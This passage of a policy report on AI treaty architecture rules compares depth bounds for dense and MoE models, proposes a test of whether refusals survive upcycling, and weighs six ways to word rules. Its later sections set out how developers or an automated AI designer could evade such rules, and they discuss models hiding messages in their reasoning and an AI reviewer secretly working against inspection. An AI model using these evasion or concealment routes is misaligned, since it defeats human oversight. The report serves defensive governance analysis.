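The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers had eight numbers each, the total would be only 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps instead of two. Depth therefore grows slowly with a model's width and in direct proportion to its number of layers.

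Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large model isn't practical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the steps in one circuit that computes the model's function, which gives an upper bound. They did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, which are dense, and also wrote a calculator that reads a model's code. At the maximum text length, the bounds were:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the calculator |
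|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The hand-derived bounds range from 173 to 188 steps per layer. Text length has little effect; doubling it adds eight steps for the smallest model.

### Whether MoE models are shallower

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the calculator on an MoE design with 11 billion active and 91 billion total parameters. It gave a depth of 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has about as many active parameters. They conclude that MoE models likely have lower depth than dense ones.

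The two figures aren't directly comparable. The MoE design has 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the difference in layers alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The MoE calculation also used texts of 512 tokens, while Gemma's used the maximum of about 128,000. The MoE model's vectors are about half as long, too. The result supports the narrower claim that a developer can build a large model with few layers by putting the extra parameters into experts. But a converted model keeps its parent's layers, so it doesn't get this benefit.

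A later result from the same calculator appears to show the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an MoE model, and 13,750 for the larger dense Gemma 4 31B. The program for the MoE model sorts tokens by expert so that each expert can process its tokens together, then undoes the sort. The calculator counts this sorting as depth, although it exists only for efficiency. An inspector who ran the calculator before and after a conversion might therefore see a large increase that has nothing to do with hidden reasoning.

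### What upcycling does to the bound

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't consider upcycling, so the estimate here is this report's own, worked out by hand from their rules. Suppose a developer converts every MLP in Gemma 3 1B into eight experts, with two active per token and weights that sum to one. Right after the conversion, the depth can't have increased, because depth is a property of the function a model computes, and the old dense circuit still computes the new model's function. The bound of 4,490 therefore still holds.

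When training makes the experts different, the old circuit no longer works, and a new one has to include them all. Each original MLP takes 28 steps, and so does each expert, but the experts can run side by side. The router can run alongside them. Its matrix takes 12 steps, and selecting two experts and normalising their weights takes about 11 more, so it finishes before the experts do. What remains is to multiply each expert's output by its weight, which takes one step, and add the eight results, which takes three. (The six unselected experts have a weight of zero.)

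Each converted layer adds four steps. Over 26 layers, that adds 104 steps and raises the bound from 4,490 to 4,594, or 2.3%. If the router had to finish before the experts could start, each layer would add about 27 steps and the bound would be about 5,190, an increase of 16%. Even with 256 experts per layer, the bound rises by only about 8%, because the router takes slightly longer than the experts and the final sum takes eight steps.

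These figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that the converted model's true depth rises at all. They do limit what further training can undo, because training can change every weight in the model but can't push the depth above the bound unless the developer also changes the design.

### Redwood's version

The definition leaves open which points count as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposes a specific standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

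- Pre-training first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code.
- The outputs are limited to tokens that got their meaning from that pre-training.
- The developer hasn't modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They add that these conditions rule out training that sends adjustments backward through the tokens as if they were ordinary internal numbers. They call the resulting measure natural-language-separated depth, or NLS depth.

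The conditions exclude several ways of hiding reasoning. A model fails the second condition if it passes its internal vectors forward in place of words or reasons in newly invented tokens with no human meaning. The third condition stops developers from getting around the second by encoding internal vectors as ordinary-looking text and decoding them at the next step. The standard is deliberately lenient about ordinary post-training, so a model's NLS depth doesn't change if reinforcement learning gradually makes its written reasoning unreadable. In exchange, a developer can work out the depth before training, from the design, the training recipe and the way the model will run.

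Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful operations in the circuit, so their numbers are lower. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. For standard transformers they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the text. The formula has no term for the number of experts. The paper never discusses converting a dense model, but a converted model meets its conditions if the dense parent did. Conversion changes the MLPs inside the blocks and leaves the tokens between one pass and the next unchanged. The converted model inherits its pre-training from the dense parent, and ordinary further training doesn't affect any of the conditions. The circuit grows at most about eightfold, and Sheffield and colleagues set their size limit roughly a million times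 above what they think current frontier models need.

By the same reasoning as before, eight experts per layer would add about 104 steps to the bound of 1,954, or 5%. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling of transformers will raise NLS depth by about 22% a year if recent trends continue. The increase from conversion would equal about three months of that growth.

### Designs that raise depth greatly

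The increase from conversion is tiny compared with the increase neuralese designs can produce. In COCONUT, a neuralese design from Meta, a thousand steps of reasoning in internal vectors multiply the depth by a thousand. For a model the size of Gemma 3 1B, this would raise the original bound from about 4,500 to about 4.5 million. Looped transformers multiply the depth by the number of loops.

The depth of DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, varies greatly with whether people can interpret its intermediate states. The model drafts a block of tokens all at once and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both the draft tokens and a set of vectors from one revision to the next. Its depth is 28.6 times that of the original Gemma model if nobody can interpret what it passes on, but only 1.1 times if people can. Engels and colleagues found that restricting each vector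 to information about the eight most likely tokens didn't reduce benchmark scores. They argue from this and other tests that the intermediate states are mostly readable, but they warn that the result may not apply to future models.

Low depth is only indirect evidence that a model's reasoning is readable. Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is substantially less informative than that of the company's earlier models. But OpenAI's chief scientist says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The cause is unclear and may include greater depth, but a model can become harder to monitor without a thousandfold increase in depth. NLS depth can also overstate the danger. It is unusually high for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of a repeated normalisation that works on only 16 numbers at a time, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw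 in their definition.

The argument that long reasoning must pass through text is about as strong after conversion as it was for the dense model. The developer has to test again after further training whether the text still describes the reasoning accurately, because that is a question about behaviour. The converted model may also do more within each step, because the experts add capacity but little depth.

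### Whether trained values persist

Developers also train models to have lasting dispositions, such as honesty or a refusal to help with certain tasks. A literature search found no direct tests of whether refusals, values or other trained dispositions persist through upcycling, although some may exist. The upcycling experiments described so far measure prediction error and task performance. For example, He et al. upcycled a 15-billion-parameter Nemotron model on a trillion tokens and reported the resulting model's score on MMLU.

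Either result is plausible. A conversion followed by gentle training resembles fine-tuning, and the experts stay close to the original MLP, so dispositions might last about as well as they do in a fine-tuned dense model. With two of eight experts active, each expert is also trained on only about a quarter of the tokens, which might slow the loss of old behaviour. But a higher learning rate moves the experts much further from the original MLP, and some conversion methods replace part of their weights with random numbers. The router might also introduce a failure that a dense model can't have, by learning to send the tokens that matter for a refusal to an expert that has lost the disposition while other experts keep it.

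An experiment could settle the question for a given model and recipe. It would start with a dense model that has already had safety training and shows stable behaviour. The experimenters would add a few harmless dispositions whose strength is easy to measure. For example, they might train the model to recommend trains over planes, or to answer in rhyme whenever a prompt mentions a particular date. They would then compare five models, here with the parameter counts of Mistral 7B and two active experts out of eight:

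| Model | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | None | Starting point |
| Converted, with normalised weights | None | Check that the copying worked |
| Converted | 100 billion tokens | Effect of conversion and training together |
| Fine-tuned dense | The same 100 billion tokens | Control with equal data |
| Fine-tuned dense | About 180 billion tokens | Control with equal compute |

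The last control gets more tokens because the converted model uses 12.9 billion parameters on each token, while the dense one uses 7.2 billion. The experimenters would measure at regular intervals how often each model refuses prohibited requests, how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, how it resolves a fixed set of moral dilemmas, and how strongly it shows the added dispositions.

The dense controls matter because further training alone will probably weaken some of these behaviours. Suppose the parent refuses 95% of prohibited requests, the dense control 80% and the converted model 78%. Further training would account for 15 of the 17 points lost, leaving two that conversion might explain. With 1,000 requests per model, the standard error of that two-point difference is about 1.8 points, so it could be chance. If the converted model refused only 60%, conversion would clearly have reduced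 refusals further.

The experimenters should repeat the comparison with several random router initializations, with low and high learning rates, and with experts that are partly random at the start. One gentle run would be weak evidence about the aggressive training that tends to produce the most capable models.

They should also test the order that developers are likely to use, which is to convert a pre-trained model and do the safety training afterwards. In that case the model has not yet learned refusals that conversion could damage, and the developer hopes to reuse the training recipe. The test would apply the same safety training to the converted model and the dense control, then compare their behaviour. A recipe tuned on a dense model could work less well when each example adjusts only the experts that the router selects.

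## Ways of writing the rule, tested on the same cases

Once officials have settled what an architecture rule is for, they have to decide how to word it. MIRI's draft treaty combines parts of four drafting methods. It uses a closed list (the Whitelist), lets its technical body approve small changes in advance, caps the compute for further training of older models, and requires inspectors to approve each run in the monitored band. Officials could also set numerical ranges for a model's settings or limit a measured property of its design.

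To compare the six methods, it helps to give each a specific wording. Suppose officials have approved the dense model Mistral 7B and then adopt one of these rules, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- Closed list: developers may use dense transformers and mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers with top-k routing, and no other design.
- Ranges: developers may use any transformer with 16 to 64 blocks, one to 16 experts per layer and one or two active experts, as long as each token goes through each block once.
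- Pre-approved changes: a developer may convert an approved dense model once, by copying its MLPs into at most eight experts with two active, and must repeat a fixed set of tests every 100 billion tokens. Any other change needs approval.
- Compute limit: a developer may change an approved model in any way, as long as the further training takes no more than a third of the compute that went into the original.
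- Depth limit: a developer may change an approved model in any way that raises its opaque serial depth by no more than a quarter.
- Rulings: a technical body decides on each proposed change.

Two of these have precedents in existing law, one in Europe and one in American medical regulation.

### The European one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies another provider's model may become a provider too. The European Commission says in its guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The new provider then has to document only the modification.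 If the original model was in the Act's systemic-risk class, which generally means that its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the modified model also belongs to that class and the new provider has heavier duties.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The Mistral 7B paper doesn't give the number of training tokens, so an outsider who upcycles the model might have to use the lower figure. With eight experts and two active, the converted model would reach that limit after training on about 430 billion tokens.

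The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. Its consultation draft used a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The two DivMoE and two Marco-MoE runs described earlier all used more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but none used more than 20% of its parent's training compute. An outside company that carried out any of the four would therefore have become a provider under the draft, but not under the final criterion.

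The larger Marco-MoE model was converted from Qwen3-0.6B. The guidelines' annex lists an unnamed model with the same size and number of training tokens as Qwen3-0.6B, and puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The limit is a third of that, or about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. Training after conversion used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP on 5.1 trillion tokens, and would have passed the limit at about 8.4 trillion tokens.

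An official could easily get this wrong by using the formula that the guidelines give for some dense models. It is the usual rule of thumb, but with total parameters. With the Marco model's 17.3 billion total parameters, it gives 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is four times the parent's training compute, when the correct figure is a fifth of it. The annex also describes a more general method, which counts the operations in each pass through the model and gives the right answer for an MoE model.

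The result also depends on who converts the model. Alibaba made both Qwen3-0.6B and the Marco models, and under the guidelines, whatever the original provider does after the "large pre-training run" counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a company can turn its own dense model into an MoE model 29 times its size without the result counting as a new model. A regulator could reply that training on 5.1 trillion tokens is itself a large pre-training run, which would start a new lifecycle. To avoid this problem, an architecture rule should apply to the change regardless of who makes it.

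The criterion appears to be unchanged since 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News* dates them to 18 July 2026, which would suggest a revised version but is probably an error.

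### Change plans for medical devices

American medical regulation has a more developed system for pre-approving changes than MIRI's draft. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device significantly. This requirement suits AI software poorly because its makers often want to retrain it on new data. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves a plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without applying again.

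For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from newer scanners, as long as the new version detects at least as many strokes in a fixed test set as the old one. If an update fails the test, the permission doesn't cover it.

The clause in MIRI's draft requires much less. The developer has to report each small modification when making it, but the clause does not require a test afterwards. A plan for upcycling could add tests. It would first describe the change, such as a single conversion to eight experts with router weights that sum to one. Before any further training, the developer would compare the converted model with its parent on a large body of text. Their outputs should match apart from rounding, so any larger difference would reveal an error or an undeclared change before the developer paid for more training. After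 that, the developer would repeat the safety tests at fixed intervals.

A pass would be weaker evidence for a general-purpose model than for a stroke detector, which has one intended use and a test set where doctors can establish the right answer for every scan. A general-purpose model has no such test set. The initial comparison doesn't have this weakness, because it only checks whether two models give the same outputs, but it covers only the moment before training resumes.

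### Five cases

Each of these cases starts from Mistral 7B:

- Untrained copy: the developer makes eight copies of every MLP, with two active and weights that sum to one, and does no training.
- Long training: the developer trains that model on a trillion tokens.
- Higher k: whoever runs the trained model raises the number of active experts from two to four.
- Small experts: the developer builds 64 experts per layer, each an eighth of the usual size, with 16 active, and trains the model on 200 billion tokens.
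- Repeated layers: the developer leaves the MLPs alone but adds a router that can send a token through all 32 blocks up to three times, then trains on 100 billion tokens.

In the table, "stopped" means the developer needs a new approval. The compute column uses the European fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Case | Closed list | Ranges | Pre-approved changes | Compute limit | Depth limit | Rulings |
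|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Long training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it passes the tests | Stopped | Allowed | Depends on test results |
| Higher k | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Might never come up |
| Small experts | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Hard to predict |
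| Repeated layers | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped | Probably stopped |

The methods agree about the untrained copy only because of how these rules are worded. A closed list that named only dense transformers would stop that copy and the next three cases.

The compute limit is the only version of the rule whose result depends on how long the model is trained. Training the converted model on a trillion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the limit, even though the design stays the same. The limit would also block training the dense model on a trillion more tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. It therefore restricts how much a model may change, whatever its architecture. Officials may want that if they aim to keep safety evidence valid.

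The two methods that forbid raising k would be hard to enforce, because MIRI's inspectors check training runs and anyone with a copy of an open model can edit k at home. The closed list allows the change because it doesn't mention k, and the compute limit allows it because there is no further training to count. The depth limit allows it for a better reason, since a higher k doesn't change the depth bound.

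The ranges exclude the model with small experts because it has 64 experts and the limit is 16. But a quarter of its experts are active, as in the ordinary conversion, and its total and active parameter counts are almost the same too. In Ant Group's experiments, the share of active experts affected training efficiency much more than expert size did. Officials who want to limit capability should therefore write the range as a minimum active share. A minimum of one in eight would allow both conversions and exclude the very sparse models that gained the most efficiency.

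The compute limit works worst on repeated layers. Even if every token made three passes, 100 billion tokens would take only about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the limit allows a change that roughly triples how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. The closed list and the depth limit both stop this model, but the closed list would also stop looped models like those in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, which the depth limit allows because they are no deeper than an ordinary transformer.

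### Evasion in small steps

A developer who can't make a large change at once may still be able to make it gradually. This works best against limits set relative to the current model. Suppose a rule lets each modification use up to a third of the compute that has gone into the model so far. After five modifications, the total can reach (4/3)⁵ ≈ 4.2 times the original compute, so the developer can add more than three times the original amount without breaking the limit. Depth can grow the same way, with three increases of 25% nearly doubling it.

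Officials can prevent this by measuring every change from the last version they approved. The FDA does something similar for ordinary software updates. In its 2017 guidance, it tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, and to consider the cumulative effect of their changes since then.

The European criterion has a related gap, because it compares one modifier's compute with the original model's. If three companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would add 90% in total without any of them reaching the limit. The Commission also permits compute estimates to be off by 30%, so a modification that a company reports at 26% might really have used 34%. The separate threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk is harder to evade in steps, since developers who start from existing weights have to count the compute that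 produced them.

Closed lists and ranges have fixed boundaries, so a developer can't get past them by making changes in small steps. If the range ends at sixteen experts, a developer can move from eight to nine and then to ten, but a model with seventeen is still outside the range.

### Relabelling and converting back

Relabelling is mainly a problem for the closed list. A developer could describe a 32-block model that makes three passes as a 96-block transformer whose blocks share weights, and "dense transformer" arguably covers that description. The ranges would still exclude the model because 96 is more than 64, and the depth limit would exclude it too. Neither rule depends on what the developer calls the design. A list can also exclude the model if each entry specifies the permitted operations and connections as well as a name.

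A company could try to get around a compute limit by changing how the developer is classified. Under the Commission's guidelines, the one-third criterion applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. If an outside company arranged to do its conversion on the provider's behalf, the work would count as part of the original model's lifecycle.

A developer could also train with a forbidden design and then remove it, for example by merging a converted model's experts back into ordinary MLPs. A rule that applies only to finished models would not cover this. MIRI's draft would cover it in any run large enough for inspection, because its Whitelist applies to the techniques used in training.

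Distillation creates a similar problem for a depth limit. A developer could train a looped model with very high depth and then distil it into an ordinary transformer. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the distilled model could inherit abilities it would not have learned by itself, and they are especially concerned that it might learn to hide messages in its written reasoning. They suggest that companies disclose when they distil from high-depth models. Compute limits have the same weakness if they use the Commission's counting method, which leaves out the compute used to train the model being imitated.

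### An AI system that searches the approved family

An AI system that designs models could follow every rule and still search for the strongest model the rule permits. The ranges above allow 49 different numbers of blocks and 31 combinations of total and active experts, or 1,519 designs, not counting different vector lengths. Training a small version of each with 10¹⁸ FLOP would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, so the whole search might count as one run, but it would still use less than a sixth of the compute at which inspections begin.

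Ant Group predicted its sevenfold saving from experiments of about this size. An automated designer might find a comparable saving without adding any new operations.

Before approving a proposed family, officials could search it for the most capable model. They would approve the family only if that model is acceptable, and otherwise narrow the ranges. This is feasible for a few numerical settings, but much harder once the search also covers data and training methods, which no list of architectures restricts. A better-equipped designer might also later find a more capable model that the officials missed.

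The other methods leave such a designer more options. Under a compute limit, it would look for the modification that gains the most from the permitted training. Under a depth limit, it could add experts, widen the vectors or improve the data. Rulings have a different weakness, because an AI system can produce proposals faster than a committee can study them. The committee would have to limit the number of proposals or rely on another AI system to sort them.

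### Checking the training code

Every method depends on someone finding out what the developer did. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, lists 28 ways to check compliance and singles out the review of training code as especially valuable.

Scher begins by conceding that much algorithmic research needs little computation. He cites a study of the new methods in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have produced about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But a group that develops a better method in secret will want to use it in a large training run, and most large clusters would be under monitoring. If inspectors review the code for every run on those clusters, they can stop the group from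 using its method at scale, but they can't stop it from using the method on hidden chips.

The reviewers would check that each method in the code was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This standard is easier to apply than most definitions of a new architecture, because reviewers can look up when a method first appeared. Under an agreement that began in 2025, they would pass sparse upcycling, published in 2022, but would have to examine 2026 variants such as SPRI and MASKerade. The standard does little to cover settings such as the number of experts, because a model with 256 experts uses a known method no matter how much more efficient it is than one with eight.

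Companies will not want foreign inspectors to read their code. Scher suggests that an AI system could read it instead and report only whether it breaks a rule. He cautions that the inspectors would need assurance that the right review takes place every time, and that the AI system must be competent, hard to trick and not secretly working against the inspection. The last condition would be hard to establish if the company under review had made the system.

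Code review suits some of the six methods better than others. The numbers of blocks and experts are usually in a configuration file, so ranges are easy to check before a run. Depth can also be estimated from the code, but sorting steps and other program details can distort an automatic estimate. Sheffield and colleagues add that unfamiliar designs may require some human judgement. Checking a compute limit requires evidence of how long the chips ran. Inspectors need the model's whole history to enforce pre-approved changes. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed record of all the code an organisation runs, which would also help expose a developer who converts a model to MoE and back.

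Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in capability. That might catch a method that the code review missed, but Scher considers the evidence weak, because nobody can predict well how capable a given training run should make a model. He also proposes restricting monitored chips to running approved models. In principle this could enforce a fixed k, since an edited configuration would no longer match the approved one. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

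Scher considers a secret data centre the hardest problem, and code review does not address it. For covert projects, he trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work more.

### Which method suits which purpose

To limit capability, officials need to cap training compute and set permitted ranges for design settings, starting with the share of experts that are active. A list of architecture names is too loose for this purpose because much of the difference in efficiency is between designs in the same family. Even with ranges, officials would also need rules on data and training methods.

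A rule based on pre-approved changes fits best if the purpose is to keep safety evidence valid. The rule can specify which tests each change requires, and the untrained copy gives those tests a clean starting point. It would help to add a compute limit, since long training can invalidate old evidence in any design. But a limit of a third of the parent's compute is too high. DivMoE's further training used only about 2% of its parent's compute, yet that was long enough for a model to lose its refusals. It would be safer to require new tests after a fixed amount of training, whatever the size of the parent.

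A depth limit is the obvious choice for keeping reasoning readable. It allows ordinary conversions, stops deep loops and applies before training starts. Sheffield and colleagues propose only that companies track and report depth, so a legal limit would go further than their proposal. It would also need a separate rule about distillation.

A technical body should rule only on cases the written rules don't cover. It can recognize that a new kind of memory is dangerous even if no list mentions it. But if the American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft relied only on their own judgement, one country could block the other's harmless runs and call each refusal a safety decision.

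### The case for a crude list

A closed list wrongly treats a model with 256 experts the same as one with two, and it bans harmless loops. The argument for using one anyway is that rivals can agree on whether a model complies. If the list defines each entry by its operations and connections, American and Chinese inspectors who read the same code should reach the same answer, and a developer can work out that answer before buying any chips.

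Scher and colleagues similarly argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language. One of their precedents is the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit gave both governments something to measure, even though a test of 149 kilotons is hardly safer than one of 151. Another precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships each navy had to scrap.

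A list of permitted designs also rightly puts the burden on people who invent something new. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on particular techniques would encourage researchers to develop others that the ban doesn't cover. If everything outside the list needs approval, researchers can't avoid the restriction by inventing a new technique.

How much harm the errors do depends on the purpose of the rest of the agreement. During a halt, a list that wrongly excludes a more efficient design does little damage, because nobody is supposed to be building more capable models. Admitting designs that are too efficient is more serious, though the FLOP caps limit the damage. If governments want AI development to continue under supervision, wrongful exclusions do more damage.

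For both kinds of agreement, a reasonable rule would begin with a short list that includes dense and top-k MoE transformers. It would set a minimum active share and a maximum depth, and pre-approve upcycling, subject to tests. Inspectors could settle most of the five cases from the code and the configuration file, and only unfamiliar designs would go to the technical body.

The list would still be slow to change. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can veto an addition, so a design that made models easier to interpret could wait for years. The draft has an exemption for safe activities, which can cover safety evaluations. Officials could extend it to small trials of unlisted designs, to get some evidence before deciding whether to add one.
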